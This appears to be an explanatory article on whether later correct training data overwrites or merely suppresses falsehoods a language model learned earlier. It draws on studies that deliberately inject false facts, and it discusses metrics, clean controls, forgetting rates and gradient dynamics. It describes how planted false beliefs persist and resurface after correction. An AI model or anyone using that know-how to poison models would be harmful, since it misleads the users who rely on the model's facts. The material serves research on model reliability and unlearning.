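# Whether later correct data overwrites falsehoods a language model learned earlier in training

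## Training stages, and what it would mean to overwrite a falsehood

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token it predicts next. During training, software feeds the network text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. Enough repetitions of "The capital of France is Berlin" will make a model more likely to predict Berlin, through the same kind of weight adjustments that made it predict Paris.

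Developers train language models in stages, and text from a later stage may contradict an error the model learned in an earlier one. For example, a newer web page might give the right figure, or a contractor might write a correct answer to a question the model used to get wrong. Training on the correct text might replace the error, or it might change only the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, while the error still affects summaries, estimates and choices that depend on it. Researchers have begun to distinguish these cases by deliberately teaching models falsehoods and then correcting them.

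### The stages

Pretraining comes first and takes up nearly all of the text. Developers gather web pages, code, academic papers and similar material, and train the network to predict each next token. The proportions are easiest to see in fully open models, whose makers publish the data and the recipe. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report them for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives its own in *K2-Horizon* (2026). For the models with about 7 billion weights, the stages compare like this:

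| Stage | Olmo 3 Think 7B | K2-Horizon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens (96.8%) | 21.9 trillion tokens (91.0%) |
| Midtraining, including training on long documents | 150 billion (2.4%) | 1.9 trillion (7.9%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion (0.7%) | 250 billion (1.0%) |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of responses | a brief stage on pairs of responses |

The percentages are shares of the tokens in the first three rows. Both teams also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, often on an automatic check.

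Most falsehoods probably enter during pretraining, partly because no one can read that much text. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents, crawled between 2013 and 2024, and kept 9.7 billion. They discarded pages that were very short, very long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, and then removed duplicates. None of these rules checks whether a claim is true. Removing duplicates may still remove some errors. The team kept the most recently crawled copy of near-identical pages, so a corrected page would tend to replace its earlier version. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) point out in *Layer of Truth* that filters for spam and toxicity do not catch a plausible sentence that contradicts an established fact. Synthetic text is another possible source, since a mistake in the process that generates it could recur in many documents. It makes up about 10 trillion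 tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data.

Near the end of pretraining, developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, and usually switch to cleaner data. This phase is called annealing, and it overlaps with what many teams now call midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining text combines the best of the pretraining data with math and code problems, general-knowledge questions and sample instructions. A correction can appear in bulk at this stage, after the model has learned the error. The amount of text in the phase varies widely. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the developers of Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent model, annealed on 5% of the highest-quality pretraining tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a run in which annealing began after about 20 trillion of 27 trillion tokens,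 which left roughly a quarter of the training for annealing and what followed.

Continued pretraining resumes next-word training of a finished base model on new documents. A company might do this to update the model or adapt it to medicine or law. The new documents can contain corrections, but they can also contain new errors. Churina and colleagues note that newly collected text mixes verified facts with speculation and coordinated misinformation. Many experiments on false facts use continued pretraining because it doesn't require pretraining a model from scratch.

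The remaining stages turn a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example prompts with the responses they want, and those responses can introduce a falsehood or correct one. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. It can correct a falsehood only if some of the pairs bear on it. The pairs for the smaller K2-Horizon models came from the models' own repetitive loops and did not concern facts. The adjustments are also very small. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, the learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸ in preference training, against a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining, although differences in batch size and objective make this a rough comparison.

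### A preference between two answers

Experimenters often write that a model "believes" a false claim, and in much of this work the word has a narrow meaning. Churina and colleagues define a belief as a learned preference between competing answers. A model believes the claim, in this sense, if it gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The false answer that experimenters trained into the model is the injected answer, and a test that asks for the fact itself is a direct probe. The basic score on such a probe is the margin:

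margin = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(injected answer | prompt)

A positive margin means that the model favors the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, who taught models false capital cities, express the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

r = exp(L_false) / (exp(L_true) + exp(L_false))

L is each answer's mean log-probability per token. If the margin also uses these means, r equals 1 / (1 + exp(margin)), so a margin of zero corresponds to r = 0.5.

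In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "The capital of France is", the true answer is Paris, the injected answer is Berlin, and each name is a single token. Before any false training, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to Paris and 0.02 to Berlin, and the rest goes to continuations such as "a" or "located". The margin is log 0.30 − log 0.02, or about 2.7, and r is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. After training on false sentences, the probability is 0.03 for Paris and 0.12 for Berlin, so the margin is about −1.4 and r is 0.80.

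The 0.80 compares Berlin only with Paris. The probability that the model writes Berlin, at the first token, is 0.12. The formula leaves out the other 85% of the probability, so r would be the same if Paris had 0.003 and Berlin 0.012. Tian and Rizoiu found that the probabilities of candidate answers and what a model writes can differ. In one experiment, a small model gave the first token of the false answer a probability of 12.79%, against 0.66% after truthful training, but still wrote no false capital on any of 55 prompts. In another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, asserted false capitals in 17 answers, even though the true capital had the higher score in ten of them.

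The scoring method can also change whether the true or the false answer ranks higher. Churina and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while Tian and Rizoiu average them in their direct probes. The two methods agree for one-token answers but can disagree for longer ones. Suppose the true answer is one token with probability 0.20, and the injected answer is a two-token name whose tokens have probabilities 0.10 and 0.90. Adding the log-probabilities gives the injected answer a probability of 0.09, so the true answer ranks higher. Averaging them raises the injected answer's score to 0.30, the square root of 0.09, so it ranks above the true answer even though the model is the same.

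Recording only whether the model prefers the true answer also discards the size of its preference. Tian and Rizoiu measured this margin in a half-billion-weight model trained on 500 false statements per country, using only the facts it still got right. On those facts, the true capital led by an average of 18.4 log units per token after truthful training and 0.15 after false training. A probe that records only which answer is ahead would show no damage on these facts.

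### Overwriting, suppression, or no effect

A correction is later training on text that states the true version of an injected falsehood the model has learned. It may have no effect, so that the model still gives the injected answer when asked directly. It may suppress the falsehood, so that the model answers direct questions correctly but the falsehood still affects other outputs or can easily return. Or it may overwrite the falsehood, so that the model behaves on every test, including further training, like one that never learned it. Resurfacing is the reappearance of a corrected falsehood under rewording, in related questions, in decisions or after more training. It is the evidence that the correction only suppressed the falsehood.

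This use of "overwrite" is stricter than that of Churina and colleagues, who apply the word when training on misinformation flips a model's preference from the true answer to the false one. It resembles a standard from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove specific content from a trained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the content. It also tests whether the content comes back after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it. Ideally the content would not come back in the retrained model, but it tends to in the unlearned one. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar result by Hu and colleagues, who revived "unlearned" content with small amounts of loosely related data and took this as a sign that unlearning methods suppress outputs instead of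 erasing what lies behind them.

All of these definitions concern behavior, which only indirectly shows what the weights still hold. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets the forgetting of newly taught facts as lost access rather than erasure, but acknowledges that its evidence is the log-probability of a single retained statement per fact. One good test can refute a claim that a falsehood was overwritten, but no number of passed tests can prove it, because an untried test might still reveal the falsehood.

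Rewording the question is the easiest test. Churina and colleagues put each fact to their models as a direct question, a paraphrase, a sentence to complete, a true-or-false item and several other forms. The wording can change the result almost completely. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on false capitals for 12 countries. When they asked it to name each capital, they counted one false answer under a strict matching rule and six under a looser one. When they asked for a sentence about each capital, they counted 11. A small Qwen model from Alibaba showed the opposite pattern, naming 11 false capitals but writing 12 true sentences.

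A further test is to ask related questions that never mention the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked about safety protocols in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Both answers should change if the model has absorbed the claim. They also tested decisions and practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Tian and Rizoiu use a guessing game in which a fixed rule turns a model's answers about capitals into a choice of card. Slocum and colleagues also challenged their models directly and examined their internal activity, and they found that a model can appear to believe a falsehood on one test but not on another. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems,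 but identified it as the mistake when asked to critique a text containing it.

Further training is the test that a finished model rarely gets. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, work out when an updated answer should survive it. They write γ for the margin right after the update and Δ for the later change in the weights, and they speak of "fallback" if Δ brings the margin to zero or below. The new answer is safe if

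γ > −⟨∇m, Δ⟩ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right measures how directly the later training pushes against the margin m. The second grows with the square of the size of the change and with κ, a bound on how sharply the margin curves. The analysis concerns small add-on weight matrices, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, it explains why two corrected models that both answer "Paris" may differ in how long the correction lasts.

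### Why every test needs a matched clean control

Further training can damage a model even if all the training text is true, so experimenters need a matched clean control to isolate the effect of a falsehood. This control is a second model trained the same way, except that true statements replace the false ones. Tian and Rizoiu added the same number of statements to both models' training data, in the same positions and with the same sentence templates, and used the same training schedule and random seed.

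Without a control, their results could easily have been mistaken for an effect of misinformation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose between options A and B 768 times in each condition. Before any added training, every reply was a valid choice. After training on false capitals, 648 replies were invalid, but after training on the true capitals, all 768 were. The model trained on true capitals answered every primary factual question correctly but responded to each request for a decision by repeating the same passage.

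Scores on broad exams also need to be compared with a clean control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, a larger Qwen model scored 77.35% at the start and 72.97% after training on the false claim that Beijing is Spain's capital. Its clean control scored 73.28%, so nearly all of the decline came from the added training rather than the falsehood, and the remaining 0.31 points are within the test's uncertainty. One control is not always enough. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with new random seeds, one clean control fell to 61.07% and the model trained on the falsehood scored more than ten points higher, which should not be taken as evidence that the falsehood helped.

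The other tests have similar problems. After false training, the models of Churina and colleagues often broke the required format in yes-or-no questions, and a malformed reply is poor evidence of what a model prefers. For some of the invented news events that Slocum and colleagues used, the original model already favored the false version, because the true events had been surprising. And if an injected answer becomes more likely during further training, the model may simply be forgetting geography, so the change counts as resurfacing only if it is larger than in a clean control given the same training.

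In a study of correction, the control has to go through the correction as well. Tian and Rizoiu start from a model that learned the falsehood and from its clean counterpart. They give each one either the true statements or an equal amount of background replay, which is ordinary text that neither repeats nor contradicts the falsehood. For any score G they then compute

(G_false, corrected − G_false, replay) − (G_clean, corrected − G_clean, replay)

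Subtracting replay separates the effect of the true statements from the effect of more training, and the clean pair shows what those statements do to a model with nothing to correct. For the falsehood to count as overwritten, the two corrected models must also match when compared directly. These comparisons depend on a clean counterpart that still works. If it fails too, as Llama's did, a poor score can't show whether the old falsehood contributed.

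## Whether a falsehood fades when later training does not mention it

Most of the text that a model trains on after learning a falsehood has nothing to do with it. A model that has learned "The capital of France is Berlin" might next train on pages about tax law, football and Python. If falsehoods fade during this unrelated training, some of a correction's apparent effect would have happened without the correction. Otherwise, errors from early pretraining may still be there at the end.

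### How unrelated text disturbs a stored fact

Facts in a network share weights. Every training step adjusts many weights to make the current batch more probable, including some that help produce the answer "Berlin". The condition Nguyen and colleagues derived for an updated answer to survive also applies to an injected answer. Its first term, the direct push against the answer, should be large for text that says "Paris" and mostly near zero for unrelated text. Unrelated text should therefore weaken the falsehood only by moving the weights a long way in other directions.

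But training on unrelated text can also suppress recall of many old facts at once. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, produced this effect in a small network trained on invented biographies, with sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]". They randomly split the possible hometowns and employers into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the network only on new people whose answers came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the network had learned the new ones. It partly recovered as the network learned them, even though the training text no longer mentioned group A, and then declined slowly.

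To explain the collapse, they built a minimal model of memory in which each fact i has a key, the pattern that a question about it evokes:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is common to all facts, e_i belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. Let h_a be the network's internal representation of an old fact a, and δ̄ the average error gradient on the new facts. Early in the new training, h_a changes at a rate of approximately

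dh_a/dt = −α δ̄

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. This shared shift favors the new answers over the old ones, even though the differences between the old facts survive. Once the network has learned the new facts one by one, a large shared component makes them harder to predict, because a normalization layer fixes the overall size of the representation and leaves less room for what is specific to each fact. Training then reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the trained network's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

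They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model from the Allen Institute, using facts it had already learned. Training on new facts about invented people made recall of the old facts collapse and then recover. With new facts about real products, recall declined and never recovered, apparently because the type of product helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The experiment covered only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways too. The old facts were also true, but the mechanism does not depend on their being true.

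Because of the shared shift, a model's written answers are an unreliable sign of whether it has forgotten a falsehood. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the minimal model still ranked the right answer to most old facts first among the answers in the same half. By the same reasoning, a model could stop writing "Berlin" while still preferring it to "Paris". The margin between the two would reveal this preference even if the model no longer gave the false answer.

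### How fast the effect of a text fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, made an early measurement of this kind of fading. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and slipped in passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, either word for word or in paraphrase. The team then continued with ordinary pretraining text for 1,500 steps. They defined retainability as the share of the original gain that is left t steps after the peak:

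R(t) = (ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Here ℓ is the log-probability of a target phrase from the passage. If it rises from −8 to −3 and later falls to −5.5, R is 0.5.

R fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

For the model with 7 billion weights, a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. The paper's other fitted values imply that the logarithms are base ten. The fading is therefore quick at first and then very slow: if a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. If the fitted lines are extended to zero, the gain is completely lost between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens later. Olmo 3's pretraining ran for almost 6 trillion tokens, so on this estimate a falsehood that appeared once near the start would have vanished long before the end. But the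 1,500 measured steps cover only about 6 billion tokens, and even the earliest estimated point of complete loss is more than ten times further out.

How fast the model forgot depended on how the text was presented and on the training settings. Ten identical copies raised the log-probability more than ten paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the projected zero point moved to between about 2 and 9 billion tokens. They measured log-probabilities and did not check what the model would write. The texts were also about fictional subjects, so the new answer did not have to compete with an earlier one, as a new answer about the capital of France would.

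A more recent experiment has a much better control. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. They had matched the documents in pairs and flipped a coin to choose which one of each pair to insert. The Allen Institute's own run, which had the same data in every other position, served as a comparison without the inserted documents. At the end of midtraining, a single exposure had raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 per token relative to its partner.

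In checkpoints saved during training, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 (roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens). These shares are upper bounds because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 500 updates late on average and so missed the true peak.

Despite this forgetting, documents from early in the run had about as much effect on the finished model as documents from near the end. Banaei and colleagues traced this to the falling learning rate. Documents inserted before update 4,000 had a peak effect of 0.084 but kept only 21% of it, while documents inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%. An error in the last part of an annealing run should therefore have a weaker effect at first, but little training remains in which it could fade. Later stages may not remove it either, since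 89% of the average effect survived the model's official instruction, preference and reinforcement training.

Repetition increased the starting effect almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 0.73 per token for papers that appeared 32 times. These figures measure the probability of a document rather than a preference between two answers, but they suggest that a much larger effect has to fade before a widespread falsehood disappears.

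*Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, provides similar evidence. Some of its models were trained on particular texts only during certain phases of pretraining, and the results show that a model can forget such text if it doesn't see it again. The suite's developers therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. By the same logic, an error is most likely to fade if it appears only in early pretraining data. Popular misconceptions, however, usually recur later. Chang and colleagues argue that when a claim recurs before the model has lost the gain from the previous exposure, the gains accumulate until the model begins to generate the claim.

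How much a model forgets also depends on its spare capacity. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model trained close to saturation cannot take in new information without overwriting old knowledge. When the model had capacity to spare, a low learning rate reduced forgetting but required many more training steps. They also nearly eliminated forgetting by having the model generate text and training it on that text alongside the new material. This method would presumably preserve the model's errors too.

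### Claims that conflict with common knowledge

Most falsehoods that anyone would want to correct have a true alternative. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, found that such falsehoods can be unusually durable. They wrote five short paragraphs that contradict common knowledge. In one, mammals came from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They reworded each paragraph at least 200 times, keeping its few unusual keywords, and mixed the results into the ordinary instructions used to fine-tune a model, which in most of their work was Google's PaLM-8B. Their main test was whether the model predicted each keyword correctly from the words before it.

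The model forgot quickly just after the last presentation, and then the forgetting leveled off. After as few as 10 presentations, it still predicted some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. When a paragraph appeared once every 1,200 steps, recall was perfect. The model forgot mundane paragraphs that used the same keywords sensibly, and scrambled versions of the originals, much faster than the claims that conflicted with what it had already learned.

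Most of these runs used two examples per batch, so an inserted paragraph made up half of its batch, and the following 10,000 steps covered only about 20,000 examples. The 1,500 steps of Chang and colleagues covered about three million much longer sequences. Sun and colleagues saw similar persistence in models from 128 million to 24 billion weights, and they also tried batches of up to 32 with a smaller model. Still, the experiment is better evidence about fine-tuning on a small dataset than about whether a falsehood survives trillions of tokens of pretraining, and it tested only five claims.

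To see why the claims lasted, the team compared the directions in which the false paragraphs and the instruction task moved the weights. The cosine similarity was 0.003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Two successive blocks of presentations of the same claim had a similarity of 0.88. The instruction training was therefore neither reinforcing the claim nor opposing it, so the first term in the condition of Nguyen and colleagues was close to zero. The low similarity doesn't show that the claims were specially protected, because two unrelated directions in a space of billions of weights are nearly always close to perpendicular. It also doesn't explain why the mundane paragraphs faded sooner.

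The team then removed the falsehoods by discarding the smaller weight changes. Every 500 steps, they kept the largest 15% of the accumulated changes and reset the rest, and at the end they did the same with the changes from the whole run. This brought recall of the false paragraphs to nearly zero and had little effect on the instruction task. It worked over a 32-fold range of insertion rates, and nobody had to identify the false text.

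They also found that, within a claim's own update, erasing the smallest 90% of changes left the memory intact, while erasing the largest 20% destroyed it. Trimming probably removed the claims anyway because they were rare in the training mix, so even their largest changes were small compared with those of the task. If so, trimming removes whatever is rare, presumably including rare truths.

The group's next paper supports this reading. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the five claims with 1,320 texts, ranging from true facts to scrambled words, and tested PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Each text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. This time, keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved the inserted text. Apparently, a falsehood repeated in consecutive batches can survive this cut, even though the cut removes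 one that appears only occasionally.

The 2025 paper also measured how far a text's influence spreads. After training on a passage that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model might describe sand or polluted water as vermilion. This effect, which the team calls priming, was stronger when the model had assigned the keyword a low probability before this training, especially below about 1 in 1,000. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut priming in PaLM-2 by a median of 96% but left the text memorized. So a model's direct recall of a falsehood and the falsehood's influence on other answers can change separately, and may fade at different rates. The team tested priming soon after inserting the texts, so how long it lasts remains an open question.

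### The form of the later text

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested later training that consists of more new claims. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they wrote twenty invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C", into Qwen3-4B one after another. Most of the facts conflicted with what the model had already learned. For each fact, the team trained a small set of add-on weight matrices and merged it into the model before starting on the next.

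The experiment compared two kinds of training text. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two formats. Varied training used 24 examples, including rewordings of the fact, questions with answers, scenarios showing its consequences, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts. The test used new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, an answer to that question was correct only if it concluded that the vessel would melt.

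After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained only on repeated statements, and 46% if it had trained only on varied examples. For a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. Distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, gave between 13% and 31%, depending on the method.

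These runs changed the form of the earlier and later facts together. To separate the two effects, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one original fact into the model and then ten more, choosing the form of the original fact and the form of the later ones independently. They did this for 24 original facts with three random seeds. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact at the end.

| Form of the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
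|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later facts raised retention by an average of 37.6 points, with a 95% interval from 28.9 to 46.3. Varying the original fact changed it by −2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. In this setting, retention of an invented claim depended mostly on the form of the later text, even though that text never mentioned the claim.

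It is less clear why varied examples help. Twenty-four steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and the team did not equalize the sizes of the updates, so some of the benefit may come from smaller changes. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe may also contribute, because repeating one sentence pushes the model hard towards a single answer. Consistent with this, for facts that the models trained on repeated statements completely failed to recall, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

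Keeping the updates perpendicular did not solve the problem. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with a penalty that reduced the overlap between successive add-on matrices, and 44.4% without it. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so the low cosine similarity in PaLM-8B doesn't by itself guarantee that a claim will last.

General damage may also account for some of the loss. After the model was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the team put each fact in the prompt, the model could still use it, correctly answering 77.4% of the questions that required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge.

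### What remains when the false answer is gone

O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether the model retained traces of facts it no longer gave in its answers. For each fact, they compared the log-probability of one standard sentence stating it in the original model, right after training on the fact, and later in training. Across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. A median of 69% of the initial gain in log-probability remained in those cases.

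That suggests that the answers had vanished and the facts had not, but a model can assign a sentence a high probability without being able to use it. The team did not show that the lost answers could be recovered, for instance from the model's internal activity. The scale also has no baseline for similar sentences that the model never saw. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, research papers that neither model had trained on became more probable by 0.042 per token in the run that contained other papers from the same source, whereas inserting a paper added only 0.023. Part of the 69% could likewise come from training on many sentences about invented facts.

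Some lost facts have later returned, which is further evidence that a missing answer does not always mean the fact was erased. Palit and colleagues recovered most of the lost facts by removing one direction from each weight update, without showing the model those facts again. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), some email addresses that a model had stopped reproducing became extractable again when later training text shared fragments with them. Corrected falsehoods can also return after more training.

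An unmentioned falsehood may last because training does little to change it. If no document in a batch bears on the capital of France, assigning Berlin a higher probability than Paris does not increase the model's loss. Unrelated text also does not specifically train the model to favor Paris again. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, for example, when a model lost one invented fact, it often answered with another.

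A falsehood can therefore fade considerably and still be the answer the model prefers. In the invented example from the previous section, false training raised the probability of Berlin from 0.02 to 0.12 and lowered that of Paris from 0.30 to 0.03. Suppose unrelated training then lowers Berlin to 0.04 and leaves Paris unchanged. Only 39% of Berlin's gain in log-probability remains, but the model still prefers Berlin, because the margin is log 0.03 − log 0.04, or about −0.3. The preference reverses only if Berlin falls further or Paris recovers, and text that mentions neither city does little to raise the probability of Paris.

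## What training on the true statement does to the false answer

Unlike training on unrelated text, training on "The capital of France is Paris" directly affects a model's preference between Berlin and Paris, because it makes Paris more probable after "The capital of France is". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the other tokens must lose some probability in total. Berlin's share of that loss depends on how probable it was before.

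### One training step

The network gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Next-word training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. If the training text continues with the true answer t, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1

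∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every other answer j

Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, scaled by a step size η. The true answer's logit rises by η(1 − p_t), and every other answer's logit falls by η p_j. The loss doesn't treat the injected answer differently from other wrong answers, so its logit falls by the same amount as that of any other wrong answer with the same probability.

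Suppose a model gives the false answer a probability of 0.90, the true answer 0.05 and a third answer 0.05, and that training can adjust each logit freely. One training step on the true answer, with a step size of 1, raises its logit by 0.95 and lowers the false answer's by 0.90 and the third answer's by 0.05. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.129 for the true answer, 0.366 for the false one and 0.048 for the third. Dividing by their sum, 0.543, gives new probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The third answer becomes more likely even though its logit fell, because the false answer's logit fell much further.

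Repeating the step gives these values:

| Steps taken | True answer | False answer | Third answer | Margin | Gain in margin at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.9 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | −1.0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.12 |

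The true answer becomes the most likely after two steps, and the false answer then falls more slowly. The false answer's probability can't exceed one minus the true answer's, so once the true answer reaches 0.99, a further step lowers the false answer's logit by at most 0.01. Some training objectives explicitly push the old answer down, but ordinary next-word training mostly stops lowering it once the true answer is much more likely. After ten steps, the false answer is still twice as likely as the third answer.

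Much of the correction comes from the increase in the true answer's logit. Over the ten steps, it rises by 3.2, while the false answer's logit falls by 2.7. The difference between the two changes is larger when the false answer starts less dominant. In the earlier example, false training left Berlin at 0.12 and Paris at 0.03, so the first corrective step would lower Berlin's logit by only 0.12 and raise Paris's by 0.97. Raising one logit takes probability from the other answers in proportion to what they had, as *ExPO* (2025) points out in a discussion of independent logits. Berlin would therefore become less likely relative to Paris but remain much more likely than Madrid or Rome.

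For an answer of several tokens, the same gradient applies at each position, given the tokens before it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows this in a derivation for preference training. A correction may therefore leave most of a long false answer untouched. Suppose each word is one token and a model has learned that India's capital is New York City. Training on "New Delhi" makes "New" more likely, and makes "York" less likely after "New". It doesn't directly lower the probability of "City" after "New York", because "New York" never appears in the training sentence. A prompt that supplies the start of the false answer might still bring out the rest.

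### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the logits as separate numbers, but a network computes them from weights that it uses for every prompt. Training on one prompt, x, therefore changes the answers to another, x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the first token of an answer y:

Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the gradient derived above, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. K measures how much the logits for the two prompts depend on the same weights. The worked example uses the training prompt itself as x′ and replaces K with the identity matrix. If K is near zero for some other prompt, the correction leaves the false answer about as likely there as before. K is probably large between an encyclopedia sentence about the capital of France and a quiz question on the subject, and smaller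 between that sentence and a request to plan a trip to the French parliament.

Because weights are shared, a correction can also change answers it was not meant to change. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used plain fine-tuning, among other methods, to teach an 8-billion-weight Llama model new answers to selected questions. The model then gave the new answer every time it was asked directly, but scored only 34% to 52% on tests of whether its answers about other facts had stayed the same.

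Training on true statements about other subjects might even make a falsehood easier to elicit. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, every document put the answer straight after the relation, as in "The capital of France is Paris". This made answers in general more likely than other continuations, without changing which answer the model ranked highest. Before the fine-tuning, the model had given wrong responses for 54 of 422 old facts. In 47 of those cases, it already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, and only a continuation that was not an answer ranked higher. In the same way, a model that ranks Berlin above other answers but usually continues "The capital of France is" with "a" or "located" might start writing Berlin after training on the capitals of Spain and Italy.

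The network computes a token's logit by comparing its internal state with an output vector for that token. When two answers have very similar vectors, a change that raises one logit also raises the other. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates that training then separates the right answer from its closest rival several times more slowly. Two capital cities probably have more similar vectors than a city and a vegetable do. If so, a plausible falsehood should take longer to correct than an absurd one, all else being equal.

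### Two answers to the same question

If the training text contains both versions, the loss is lowest when the model gives some probability to each. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives the gradient in a more general form, as the model's probabilities minus those in the training data. If a share q of the sentences give the true answer, the average gradient on that answer's logit is p_t − q, which is zero when the model's probability for the answer, p_t, equals q. A model trained on equal numbers of sentences for Paris and Berlin, in the same wording, fits them best by giving each city a probability of 0.5.

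In a correction, the later text contains only the true version, so the gradient approaches zero only as the model's probability for the true answer approaches 1. If the false answer is still likely after training, either training stopped early or the correction didn't reach some of the contexts in which the model uses the fact.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether a new answer replaces an old one, although in their experiment the new answer was the false one. They took 2,000 facts about capitals, authors, mothers, universities and categories, and replaced the right answer to each with a wrong one. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false versions and tested every fact with ten differently worded prompts. The original model had answered 30.0% of the facts correctly. After training, the results for those facts were:

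| Answers the model gave across the test prompts | Share of previously known facts |
|---|---|
| Only the new, false answer | 29.1% |
| Both answers | 37.2% |
| Only the old, true answer | 12.2% |
| Neither | 21.4% |

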